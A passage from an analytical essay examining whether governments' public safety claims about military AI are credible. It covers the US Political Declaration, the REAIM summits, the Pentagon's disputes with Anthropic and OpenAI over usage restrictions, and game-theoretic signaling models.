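The United States then used its own policies as the model for an international text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it presented at The Hague in February 2023. Breaking Defense (2023) described the contents as non-binding principles "based on Pentagon policies". The clearest guide to the final version is *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), by Shawn Steene, a Pentagon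 official who helped develop the Declaration, and Chris Jenks, a legal adviser to the US Army.

States that endorse the Declaration agree to implement ten measures. They should review whether their uses of AI are lawful, have senior officials oversee high-consequence systems, train the people who use AI, and test each system throughout its life. They should also be able to respond when a system behaves in unintended ways, for example by switching it off. The measures cover all military AI, including software that recommends targets, so the Declaration has a wider scope than Directive 3000.09.

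The reporting duties are light. Endorsers must make their commitment public and release "appropriate information" about how they are implementing the measures, but each government decides what information is appropriate.

States that endorse the Declaration do not have to prove anything to one another. It is not legally binding, and it calls for systems that are auditable by a state's own "relevant defense personnel". Steene and Jenks explain that this wording is not meant to let anyone outside a country's defense establishment conduct an audit. States had an understandable reason to want that limit, since an audit could reveal a weapon's weaknesses. But because of the limit, an endorsement shows only that a government has accepted the rule.

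*U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, a Pentagon news story (Vergun, 2023), reports that Vice President Harris announced 32 endorsers on November 1, 2023, and that there were 47 later that month. The number reached 54 by March 2024 and 58 by November 2024.

American officials treated the growing list of endorsements as an achievement in itself. Vergun opens by describing the United States as "leading global efforts to build strong norms". DefenseScoop (2024) reports that in October 2024 Hicks listed the support of "close to 60" countries among the accomplishments that the Pentagon's AI office had helped bring about. This is norm leadership, the standing a state gains by appearing to set the standards it asks others to follow. Each new endorsement added to that standing but provided no evidence about American weapons.

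In March 2024 the State Department hosted 161 participants from 60 countries, and the endorsing states went beyond signing by planning three working groups, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). If the meetings had continued, governments might have learned something about one another's procedures.

The process stopped after the change of administration in 2025, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. The same article describes the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, which mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle and sets "any lawful use" as the only constraint on how AI is used. The United States, which wrote the Declaration, has stopped leading the work but does not appear to have announced a withdrawal, so the text and its endorsements still exist.

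### The REAIM summits

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) are a separate effort, which the Netherlands started in 2023. South Korea hosted a second summit in Seoul in 2024, and Spain hosted the third in A Coruña in February 2026. Each produced a document that governments could endorse: the *Call to Action*, the *Blueprint for Action* and the *Pathways to Action*. None is enforceable, as Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, point out. (Horowitz had left the government by then.)

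The A Coruña document was supposed to turn the general principles of the earlier summits into practice. It invites states to conduct legal reviews, keep audit trails, create ways to report incidents, and link each system to the specific uses they have tested it for (REAIM, 2026). Other items are softer. For example, states should "consider" risk assessments before deployment and "encourage" clear chains of command.

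Reporting is voluntary. Governments may share information about their policies and oversight "where consistent with national security", and may explore visits to one another's facilities on the same condition. A state that kept all the recommended records would have good evidence about its own procedures and failures, but would not have to show it to anyone.

Thirty-five of the 85 countries at the A Coruña summit endorsed its declaration on the day, according to a Reuters story in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Three weeks later the number had reached 40, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) from RSIS, a research school in Singapore. An undated list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45 endorsers, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Turkey and Ukraine. The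 United States, China, Russia, India and Israel are not on the list.

The United States had endorsed both earlier documents. RSIS reports that China endorsed the 2023 document but not the 2024 one, while Reuters reports that China endorsed neither. RSIS is probably right about 2023, because Reuters combines the two documents into a single "blueprint for action".

These lists are a poor guide to which states are careful, because a government can gain or lose a place on one without changing how it tests weapons. Turkey endorsed the A Coruña document, but *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that at the UN weapons talks in Geneva it supports the American preference for guidelines over a binding treaty. The United States decided not to endorse the document, but every requirement of Directive 3000.09 remained in place.

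### Decoupling

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan offered an explanation for such gaps in their 1977 article *Institutionalized Organizations*. They argued that organizations adopt formal rules partly because outsiders expect them to, and that having the rules brings legitimacy and resources. But following every rule closely could get in the way of the work, so organizations keep the rules and the daily work apart. They called this decoupling.

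On this theory, a decoupled organization states its goals vaguely and avoids close inspection, because an inspector might expose the gap between its policies and its practice. Nobody has to lie, since managers can assume in good faith that their staff are doing the right thing and not look too closely. The article is theoretical, so it gives a reason to look for decoupling in the Pentagon but no evidence that it occurs there.

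The central standard in the American documents is "appropriate" human judgment, and the Declaration limits audits to a state's own personnel. But each of these features also has an innocent explanation. Different weapons need different levels of supervision, and even an army that followed every rule would not want rivals to inspect its software.

The "gold standard" statements of 2025 are better evidence, because the United States kept claiming to lead in responsible use after it had stopped running the Declaration process and while it was opposing the UN resolution. Its reputation for leadership no longer depended on the diplomacy that had helped build it. This does not show that the Pentagon's internal procedures had lapsed, because officials could have gone on testing and reviewing weapons as before.

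CSIS found in 2022 that, nearly ten years after the first directive, no part of the department had even tried to put a weapon through the senior review. CSIS took this as perhaps the strongest proof that the review was rigorous. Under Meyer and Rowan's theory, the review may instead have existed mainly for display while engineers worked on weapons that did not need it. Or perhaps nobody wanted a weapon that required the review. We can't tell from the lack of submissions which explanation is right.

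Colonel Pelini's mistake is some evidence against decoupling. He was responsible for developing defenses against drones, and he believed that policy forbade a kind of autonomy that it allowed and exempted from the senior review. If he acted on that belief, the directive restricted his work more than its authors intended. People usually ignore a rule that exists only for show, but Pelini seems to have taken this one seriously.

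### Do published rules bind their authors?

A competing view is that a published rule binds the government that wrote it, because critics can quote it. The political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink called this tactic "accountability politics". After the Soviet Union and its allies signed the Helsinki accords in 1975, for example, dissidents used the human rights provisions against those governments. A government might likewise make a safety claim for the sake of its reputation and later have to live up to it.

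There is some evidence for this in Congress, where Senator Mark Kelly introduced *S. 4682* (U.S. Senate, 2026) in June 2026. The bill would set requirements for "human judgment in the use of force" by autonomous weapons, which is almost the directive's own phrase. The Pentagon's wording has given legislators a starting point, and it is harder for officials to reject a standard they have praised abroad for years. The bill has not become law, so it shows that critics can use the Pentagon's language, but not that they can make the Pentagon obey it.

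Governments also put effort into the wording of non-binding texts, which suggests they expect it to matter. At the Geneva talks in March 2026, the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, the Lieber Institute reports. Before the September session ended, the United States and Russia sought late changes and deletions to a non-binding draft, according to Le Poidevin, and the United States formally approached at least six countries for support.

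The reluctance in A Coruña may have a similar cause. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding document. Other participants blamed tensions between the United States and Europe, so the low number of endorsements can't be attributed to the text alone.

If specific wording gives critics power, a government that wants freedom of action has a reason to prefer vague wording. An engineer can often check whether a person can control a machine, but "good faith" depends partly on what the operator was thinking. The United States can also reasonably defend its choice by arguing that an operator can have full control of a weapon and still approve its recommendations without thinking.

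The United States has resisted firmer commitments before. In March 2023, a month after presenting the Declaration, the State Department told Breaking Defense that it was "not the right time" to negotiate a binding agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. In November 2026, countries at the Geneva talks agreed to continue them until 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

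Even a specific standard has little force if critics can't see what the armed forces are doing. The American remark about operators who reflexively press a button is unusually easy to quote against any unit that approves strikes within seconds, but critics would first have to find out how long the operators took.

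## Who rewards safety claims and who penalizes them

A safety claim benefits a government only if someone who hears it can give something in return. An ally can let the government use a runway, a software company can supply its product, and other governments can stop demanding a treaty. Each can withdraw its help if it learns that the claim was overstated. Other listeners prefer speed to caution, so a government that wants to impress them has a reason to say little about safety.

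### Allies

American forces usually fight far from home, so they depend on other countries for bases, permission to cross their airspace, and troops who fight beside them. In the June 2026 letter to Hegseth, Senator Gallego (2026) warned that they could lose this help after an accident. If an autonomous weapon hit friendly troops or local civilians, the host country might restrict or revoke American "access, basing, or overflight rights". He added that an adversary could manipulate a hastily fielded weapon to cause such an accident.

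If Gallego is right, an ally can discover that a safety claim was overstated without inspecting the weapon or seeing a test report, because it will notice if a drone hits a farmhouse near the base. A rival that knew how to deceive the drone could time such a strike, for example for the week before the host country's parliament votes on renewing the base agreement.

Gallego also asked whether the Pentagon had briefed allies on autonomous weapons in or passing through their territory, and how regularly. NOTUS reported the following week that he had not heard back, although his June 26 deadline had not yet passed. An ally that gets detailed private briefings has less need to rely on public assurances.

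Allied governments also have to consider their own voters. Erik Lin-Greenberg's *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020) cites a survey in which 74 percent of South Koreans and 72 percent of Germans opposed lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 52 percent of Americans. South Korea and Germany together hosted more than 60,000 American troops, and Lin-Greenberg reasoned that in a future war their governments might oppose an ally's use of such weapons on their territory.

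A safety claim would win over only some of these voters. Lin-Greenberg points out that some people doubt the technology works, while others think it is wrong to let a computer decide to use force. Good test results might reassure the first group, but the second would want a restraint claim. The claim that a human is always in the loop appeals to both groups, which may help explain why officials repeat it even though Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop.

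Allies can also withhold data. Software that recognizes missile sites has to learn from many images of them, and an ally may have better images of a shared enemy than the United States does. Governments hesitate to share such data because they cannot control how it will be used. Lin-Greenberg gives the example of Turkey, which may have used intelligence meant for operations against Islamic State to target Kurdish forces. An assurance of responsible use could make allies more willing to share.

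All of this concerns what allies could do. Gallego's letter cites no country that closed a base or asked for an assurance because of American military AI, and Lin-Greenberg's survey measured the views of citizens, whose governments may think differently. Germany, Japan and South Korea endorsed the A Coruña declaration, which the United States declined to endorse in 2026. That suggests they want to be seen as careful, but it does not show that they would deny American forces access to their bases.

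Some allies may care more about power than about caution. When the White House told the Pentagon in 2024 to adopt AI faster, The Japan Times (2024) quoted a prediction that other countries would feel pressure to follow for fear of falling behind. Allies also differ in how much they trust AI, so a promise to adopt it slowly might please Japan but worry Poland. In a 2018 survey that Lin-Greenberg cites, 13 percent of Japanese respondents trusted AI, compared with 40 percent of Poles and 43 percent of Turks.

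### Governments that want a treaty

A government with well-regarded rules can argue that other countries should copy them instead of negotiating a treaty. If they agree, the government gains standing and keeps its freedom to develop weapons. American diplomats came close to making this argument in November 2025, when they opposed the UN resolution on military AI and called their own country the "gold standard" in the same statement.

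The argument met more resistance a year later at the Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva. Any of the convention's 128 member states can block an agreement because decisions require consensus. ABC News reports that before the meeting, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. Belgium is a NATO ally of the United States, so American assurances had not persuaded every ally that a treaty was unnecessary.

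The conference ended on November 21, 2026 with a much weaker text. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026), who works for the pro-treaty group Lex International, describes how the wording changed. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegates had put the proposal's main parts in square brackets, which mark disputed wording, and someone had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate".

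Supporters of a treaty then made concessions to win over Russia and the United States. The protocol became an "instrument" with both binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still called for states to negotiate an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". By half past three, the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions, and "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate". States have until 2028 to elaborate the instrument, which may not be binding.

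Safety claims probably did little to produce this result. Under a consensus rule, a government can block a treaty without persuading anyone that its own rules are good enough. A reputation for care can still make blocking less embarrassing, but the United States may not have needed one, because Russia took most of the blame. Løvold accuses both countries of weakening the text but says it was Russia that refused to accept the word "negotiate". Neither Løvold nor ABC News quotes an American delegate, so it is unclear from their accounts whether the United States offered its directive as an alternative that week.

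The United States had been publicizing its rules on autonomous weapons for 14 years, yet most countries at the conference still wanted a treaty. If the United States was promoting its norms to make a treaty seem unnecessary, it had not convinced those countries.

### Suppliers and engineers

The Pentagon buys much of its AI from companies whose main customers are civilians and whose engineers can easily find other work. In 2018, Google employees protested the company's role in Project Maven, which then used AI to analyze drone video. They wrote that Google "should not be in the business of war", and the company gave up the contract, as Lin-Greenberg describes. A military that can convince engineers that it is careful should find it easier to keep them working on its projects.

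A larger dispute began in the fall of 2025 between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. The fullest account of the facts is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always forbidden two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon had accepted this, and in July 2025 it gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. It then asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic removed most of them but kept those two.

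Anthropic's case was partly about reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the limits reflected what the company knew about its models' failures, not doubts about the military's expertise. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes a statement in which he said autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but current AI was not reliable enough to power them. His objection to mass surveillance concerned Americans' rights and gaps in the law, which better software would not fix. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

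The Pentagon argued that commanders, not a vendor, should decide how the military uses its tools within the law. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter its model during an operation. He also said that the company had wanted the Pentagon to call it in real time for permission to make exceptions, and that one of its executives had questioned the use of its technology in an operation. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, made the argument more generally in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. A company may turn down the government's business, Thayer wrote, but it creates uncertainty if it supplies a vital tool and keeps control over its lawful uses.

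On February 24, 2026, Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives that their concerns were "understandable" but that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company three days to allow all lawful uses of its products. When it refused, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using them, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, which bars a company from sensitive military systems. He did so under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

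On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the district court in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it due process and misused the law in question. The evidence before her showed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. She also held that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

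On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. The majority called the Pentagon's decision reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause operations to fail. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

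On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicts that the court will agree, because it has reversed several pro-executive rulings since 2018.

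For reputation, what the Pentagon was willing to say matters more than who wins its dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic wanted a written restriction, and the Pentagon would not sign one. Yet in the same month the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said publicly that the department did not want to use AI to develop "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. The department gave the public, without any contractual obligation, an assurance close to the one it refused to give its supplier in a contract.

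Parnell may still have been sincere, since an official could have no wish for such weapons and also believe that no company should have a say. But a statement of what the department wants today does not bind it next year, and Directive 3000.09 allows such weapons.

The dispute also shows that a supplier has limited power to punish the military. Claude was important to American operations, and NOTUS cites reports that it helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. Hegseth still believed he could replace it, and he threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply it without restrictions. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. Other companies may now hesitate to refuse the Pentagon's terms, whether or not the courts uphold the designation.

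### OpenAI's agreement

Late on February 27, the day of Hegseth's deadline, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon with AI. Axios' *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models* (2026) reports that Altman said the department had accepted red lines similar to Anthropic's. OpenAI published part of the contract the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The excerpt cites Directive 3000.09 by name and date, so in this case the directive helped to reassure an actual supplier.

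One of OpenAI's red lines is "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems", but its contract with the Pentagon is narrower. The contract permits "all lawful purposes" and bars the Pentagon from letting the AI direct autonomous weapons by itself "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires only "appropriate" human judgment, not a human in the loop. If that directive is the relevant policy, the clause might not rule out an autonomous weapon that has passed the directive's senior review.

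The contract is firmer about testing. It cites the directive "dtd 25 January 2023", under which any AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems must undergo rigorous testing in realistic environments before deployment. OpenAI argues that the contract fixes current standards, so later policy changes will not loosen them. This is plausible for testing, because the clause cites a dated version of the directive. The clause on human control refers only to "Department policy", without a date, so it is less clear that it would survive a revision such as the one NSPM-11 has since ordered.

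In addition to its contract, OpenAI relies on providing its models only through the cloud, running its own safety software and having staff with security clearances work with the government. It says that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon, which the contract does not allow. That argument is good when a drone has to work without a radio link. But a drone with a reliable connection could in principle receive its targets from a model on a distant server, so OpenAI's monitoring would also matter.

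In a leaked internal memo, which Judge Lin's order describes based on a news report, Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about them. He had just negotiated over the same issues, but he was also a competitor who had lost the business that day. The published clauses support a milder criticism, that the contract promises less about autonomous weapons than OpenAI's red line does.

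### Reasons to say less about safety

Governments also want to deter rivals from attacking by making them expect to lose, and a rival is more likely to be deterred by weapons that it thinks are fast and numerous. Claims that a weapon is reliable support deterrence, since a weapon that works as intended is more frightening than one that often fails. But deterrence can suffer when a government says that humans direct its weapons. If a person must approve each attack, a rival may conclude that it can act faster than the operator can.

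The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 9, 2026 is mostly about speed and opens under the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance" (Department of War, 2026). In the section on responsible AI, titled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", the department orders officials to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. That order led to the final confrontation with Anthropic.

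The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI, according to GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The senior review of autonomous weapons is required by Pentagon policy, not by statute, so on a literal reading the board could waive it. GovCIO quotes Michael saying "speed defines victory in the AI era".

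The Pentagon clearly wanted outsiders to hear this. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes how it issued the strategy with two other memoranda, then followed them with a speech by Hegseth and a press release. The aim may have been to deter China or Russia, but Hegseth may also have wanted to hurry his own staff, attract companies that sell AI or please political supporters who dislike talk of AI safety. Trump's order against Anthropic called it a "radical left, woke company", so a cautious statement could itself be damaging among those supporters.

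The new tone drew criticism from other listeners, who may reasonably suspect that a government has dropped its safeguards when it stops talking about them. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) stated that the January memo had "apparently" removed the requirement for appropriate human judgment, and urged governments in Geneva to respond. The requirement is part of Directive 3000.09, which the White House did not order the Pentagon to revise until June.

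Officials also have a security reason to say little, since a detailed account of how a weapon passed its tests could help an enemy defeat it. The Pentagon's silence about its reviews protects careful and careless programs equally, and it means officials can easily give only general assurances.

Officials may also fear being held to their words. The Pentagon could rewrite its policy on its own, but the OpenAI contract turned parts of that policy into a promise to a company, which can end the agreement if the Pentagon breaks it. In the Anthropic litigation, Judge Lin used Trump's and Hegseth's social media posts as evidence against them, along with an email in which Michael told Amodei "we are very close here" the day after the designation. None of these was a safety claim, but a lawyer who had read the ruling would probably advise officials to make fewer specific promises of any kind.

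### What the hypothesis predicts

If governments overstate safety for the sake of their reputation, the benefit depends on what the listener can give and how much the claim influences the listener. The risk depends on the penalty and the chance that the listener learns the truth. Safety claims would therefore be strongest when a government most needs its allies and suppliers and they are unlikely to find out the truth. Governments would also favor claims about facts that outsiders can't observe. For example, an official would be quicker to say that a person approved every strike than that no strike killed a civilian, because reporters can sometimes count the dead.

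The American statements of 2023 fit well with an incentive to overstate safety, but they are weak evidence that officials did so. The Pentagon published its revised directive on autonomous weapons in January, and in February the State Department presented the Political Declaration on military AI and began seeking endorsements. Officials needed other governments' support, and they revealed almost nothing about how the directive worked in practice. But officials who sincerely believed in their safeguards would have behaved in much the same way.

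The change by 2026 is harder to explain. The United States was at war with Iran, and a large air campaign normally needs other countries' bases and airspace. The military also relied more on commercial AI than before. The hypothesis predicts that both conditions would lead to more reassurance than in 2023, yet the January strategy mocked the language of responsible AI. The simplest explanation is that a new administration had different beliefs and different supporters. The hypothesis could still fit if domestic supporters had become the most important audience, but it predicts nothing if any change of tone can be attributed afterward to a change of audience.

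Comparing statements by the same administration is a fairer test, because its beliefs probably changed little within a few months. In January 2026 the Pentagon told its leaders to insist on any lawful use. In February, while it was arguing with one supplier and negotiating with another, Parnell denied that it wanted weapons without human involvement, and the department agreed to cite the directive in a contract. In June, after a senator had demanded answers, an official told NOTUS that a human had "always been in the loop". The safety claims appeared when the department was dealing with people who could withhold something from it, as the hypothesis predicts. But they also appeared when somebody asked about safety, and officials tend to talk about whatever reporters and negotiators ask them, so this pattern supports the hypothesis only modestly.

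The June statement also fits poorly with the part of the prediction about exposure. The mistaken strike on the Iranian girls' school had already drawn attention to how American forces choose targets, which might have led a calculating official to speak more carefully, but the official claimed more human involvement than the directive requires. Perhaps the official judged that outsiders would still be unable to check who had approved a given strike, or perhaps nobody calculated at all.

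The strongest reassurances may also be private. If the Pentagon gave host governments such assurances about the weapons on their territory during the war, its claims to allies could have become stronger even as its public tone became harsher. An answer to Gallego's question about briefings would help show whether that happened.

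## When a safety claim carries information

Listeners learn something from a safety claim only if careful governments are more likely to make it than careless ones. A small model, with figures invented for illustration, shows when that happens.

### A model of overclaiming

Suppose each state is either careful or careless with its military AI. A careful state carries out the tests and reviews it talks about, and a careless one skips many of them. Whether a careless state claims to be careful depends on three quantities:

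- **R** is what it gains if others believe the claim.
- **L** is what it loses if they later learn the truth.
- **p** is the exposure probability, the chance that they do learn it.

The expected loss is p times L, so a careless state overclaims when R is greater than pL.

Suppose a state gains R = 10 from claiming its program is safe and loses L = 40 if the claim is exposed as false. A careless state then benefits from overclaiming whenever the probability of exposure, p, is below 10/40, or 0.25. If p is 0.1, its expected loss is 4, so it makes the claim. The careful state makes the same claim because it is true. A heavier penalty could deter the careless state even when exposure is rare, but at p = 0.1 the penalty would have to rise from 40 to more than 100.

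So far the listeners have believed every claim. More realistic listeners know that some claims are false and discount them all. Suppose that half of all states are careful and always make the claim, that silence earns nothing, and that a claim listeners find 50 percent credible earns half of R. If every careless state also makes the claim, only half of the states making it are careful, so listeners find it 50 percent credible and it earns 5. At p = 0.1 the expected loss is 4, so the careless states all keep making the claim.

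At p = 0.2 the expected loss is 8, so the careless states won't all make the claim, because it would then earn them only 5. But if none of them made it, listeners would believe every claim, and a careless state could earn 10 by making one. In equilibrium, one careless state in four makes the claim. Listeners are then 80 percent confident in it, so it earns 8, the same as the expected loss. In this version, a claim gradually becomes more credible as p rises from 0.125 to 0.25, and above 0.25 listeners can believe it completely.

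### What a rival should infer

A rival that can't inspect a program can still estimate how likely a careful state and a careless state would each be to act as this one did. It can then use Bayes' rule to update its belief that the state is careful. The updated probability is the probability that the state is careful and acted this way, divided by the total probability that it acted this way, whether careful or careless.

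Suppose the rival starts out 50 percent confident that a state is careful. The state then announces that its military AI is safe, which 95 percent of careful states and 90 percent of careless states do. The rival's new confidence is:

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) = 51 percent

The announcement has barely raised the rival's confidence in the safety claim, and repeating it would not help much. Ten independent statements of this kind would raise that confidence to 63 percent, but a speech, a press release and a statement at the UN usually come from the same government policy, so together they are only slightly stronger evidence than one statement.

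Now suppose the state does something that 60 percent of careful states do but only 10 percent of careless ones do, such as letting foreign engineers watch a field trial. The same calculation then gives a probability of 0.30/0.35, or 86 percent, that the state is careful. If the state does not do it, the probability falls to 0.20/0.65, or 31 percent. The state may still be careful, because 40 percent of careful states also decline.

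The rival's initial confidence also matters. If it were only 20 percent, the announcement would raise it to 21 percent, while the act would raise it to 60 percent, a large increase that would still leave the rival with serious doubts.

### Costly signals

Careful states will do something much more often than careless ones only if it is more worthwhile for them. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) applied this idea to education. Employers can't see how productive an applicant will be. But if studying is harder for less able people, a degree can indicate ability even when the course taught nothing useful.

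The field trial could work the same way. A careful state might lose 3 by letting foreigners watch, mostly in secrecy. A careless state would also reveal that it had failed its tests or never run them, so it might lose 15. With R at 10, only the careful state would open its trials. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) explains that a signal can be credible even if an honest sender loses nothing by sending it, as long as a dishonest sender would.

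*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can send costly signals to other states. They can tie their hands by making a commitment that their own public will punish them for breaking, or they can sink costs by doing something expensive up front, such as mobilizing troops.

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) shows that sunk costs and tied hands differ both in when the state pays and in whether the cost depends on what it does later. Combining the two distinctions gives four kinds of signal, adding installment costs and reducible costs. Installment costs are fixed costs that the state will pay in the future. When the United States builds a nuclear base in an ally's country, for example, construction is a sunk cost and maintenance is an installment cost. Reducible costs are paid now, but the state can partly recover them through later actions.

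CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, applied the four kinds to AI in its 2023 report *Decoding Intentions*.

| Kind of signal | When the state pays | Does the cost depend on later conduct? | CSET's examples for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays if it breaks its word | Policy statements, votes in international bodies, public commitments to test models |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Test facilities, licensing rules for algorithms |
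| Installment costs | Later | No | Sustained verification, tools to account for AI chips in data centers |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, it can recover some of the cost | More interpretable models, alternative designs for AI-enabled systems |

One of the three case studies in CSET's report *Decoding Intentions* covers military AI and autonomy. CSET is mainly concerned that governments competing to deploy AI may misread one another and escalate a conflict by accident. According to its *Summary of Decoding Intentions*, governments should therefore consider how and through which channels to reveal a capability, as well as whether to reveal it, and weigh transparency against security. CSET recommends practicing with costly signals in exercises with allies and competitors, partly because signals can be noisy and confuse some audiences.

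Directive 3000.09 and the Political Declaration would count as tying hands under CSET's classification, since both are public commitments. But breaking a commitment hurts a government only if somebody notices and objects. In the model, the expected penalty is pL, which at p = 0.1 is 4, too little to stop a careless state from publishing the same policy. Likewise, the American vote for the 2024 UN resolution on military AI tied the country's hands only to the extent that other governments penalized it for changing sides a year later.

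Sunk costs can make a safety claim informative if they are large enough. Suppose the claim is believable only from a state that has built an expensive test center. If the center costs 3, a careless state still comes out ahead by 3, because it gains 10, spends 3 and expects to lose 4. If the center costs 7, the careless state would lose 1, so it has no reason to build one. The careful state would still gain 3 after spending 7 of its 10 on the center.

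Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, are more pessimistic about sunk costs. They ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argue that an aggressive state would gain even more from its rivals' trust than a restrained one, so it would accept any sunk cost that the restrained state would. But the stakes of that claim are enormous. A state that lies about its testing probably has less to gain, so the cost of a signal is more likely to deter it.

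Reducible costs look more promising for safety claims. An interpretable model, one whose workings people can follow, may be expensive to develop. A careful state recovers some of that money because its engineers use the model to find faults before they cause accidents, while a state that never looks for faults recovers much less. Quek also found in controlled experiments that all four kinds of signal made a commitment more credible when the costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when the costs were low.

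### Why reassurance is harder than a threat

Yoder argues that states find it systematically harder to show good intentions than to show willingness to fight. A government that intends to carry out a threat loses nothing by staking its reputation on it, because it never expects to back down. Reassurance usually has a downside even for an honest government. For example, a state that reduces its forces to look peaceful is more exposed to other enemies.

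Yoder writes about states' goals, but much the same is true of safety. Because enemies could exploit test records, many careful states would refuse to open them, which makes openness a less useful signal. Suppose only 20 percent of careful states and 10 percent of careless ones opened their records. Opening them would raise a rival's confidence that a state is careful from 50 to 67 percent, while keeping them closed would lower it only to 47 percent.

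The penalty for a broken assurance may also be small. Voters often care more about their country's toughness than about promises to a rival, and Yoder cites experiments in which they punished broken assurances less than empty threats, or not at all. However, Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment by Takei which found that public disapproval can make assurances credible.

Allies might punish a broken assurance instead, but Yoder says this requires that the speaker has allies that matter to it, that they disapprove of what it did, and that they can leave. A country that depends on American protection may be angry to learn that the Pentagon overstated its testing and still keep its bases open. In the model, L would then be far smaller than the ally's anger suggests.

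### One statement, two audiences

Cheap talk is a statement that is no harder or riskier for the speaker to make when it is false than when it is true. If nobody could ever expose a false safety claim, p would be zero and the claim would be cheap talk. It might still carry information, because allies and rivals hear the same words and the speaker may want them to draw different conclusions.

Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, worked out when a claim carries information. In their model, a speaker knows a fact that two listeners do not. Each listener acts on what she believes, and the speaker cares about both actions.

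Suppose a government wants its ally to think that its weapons program is careful, and its rival to think that the program is fast and ruthless. Neither could trust a private claim, because the government would tell each the same thing whatever the truth was. A public claim reaches both, so the government has to choose which one to impress. Suppose a reputation for care brings a gain of 10 with the ally, but a loss with the rival of 6 for a careful state and 12 for a careless one. The careless state might lose more because speed is its only strength. A careful state then gains 4 by announcing that it is careful. A careless state would lose 2 by making the same claim, so it advertises its speed instead. Both tell the truth, even though nobody can check. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline.

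The result depends on the two states having different amounts to lose. If each state lost 6 with its rival by seeming careful, both would gain 4 from the claim, so both would make it.

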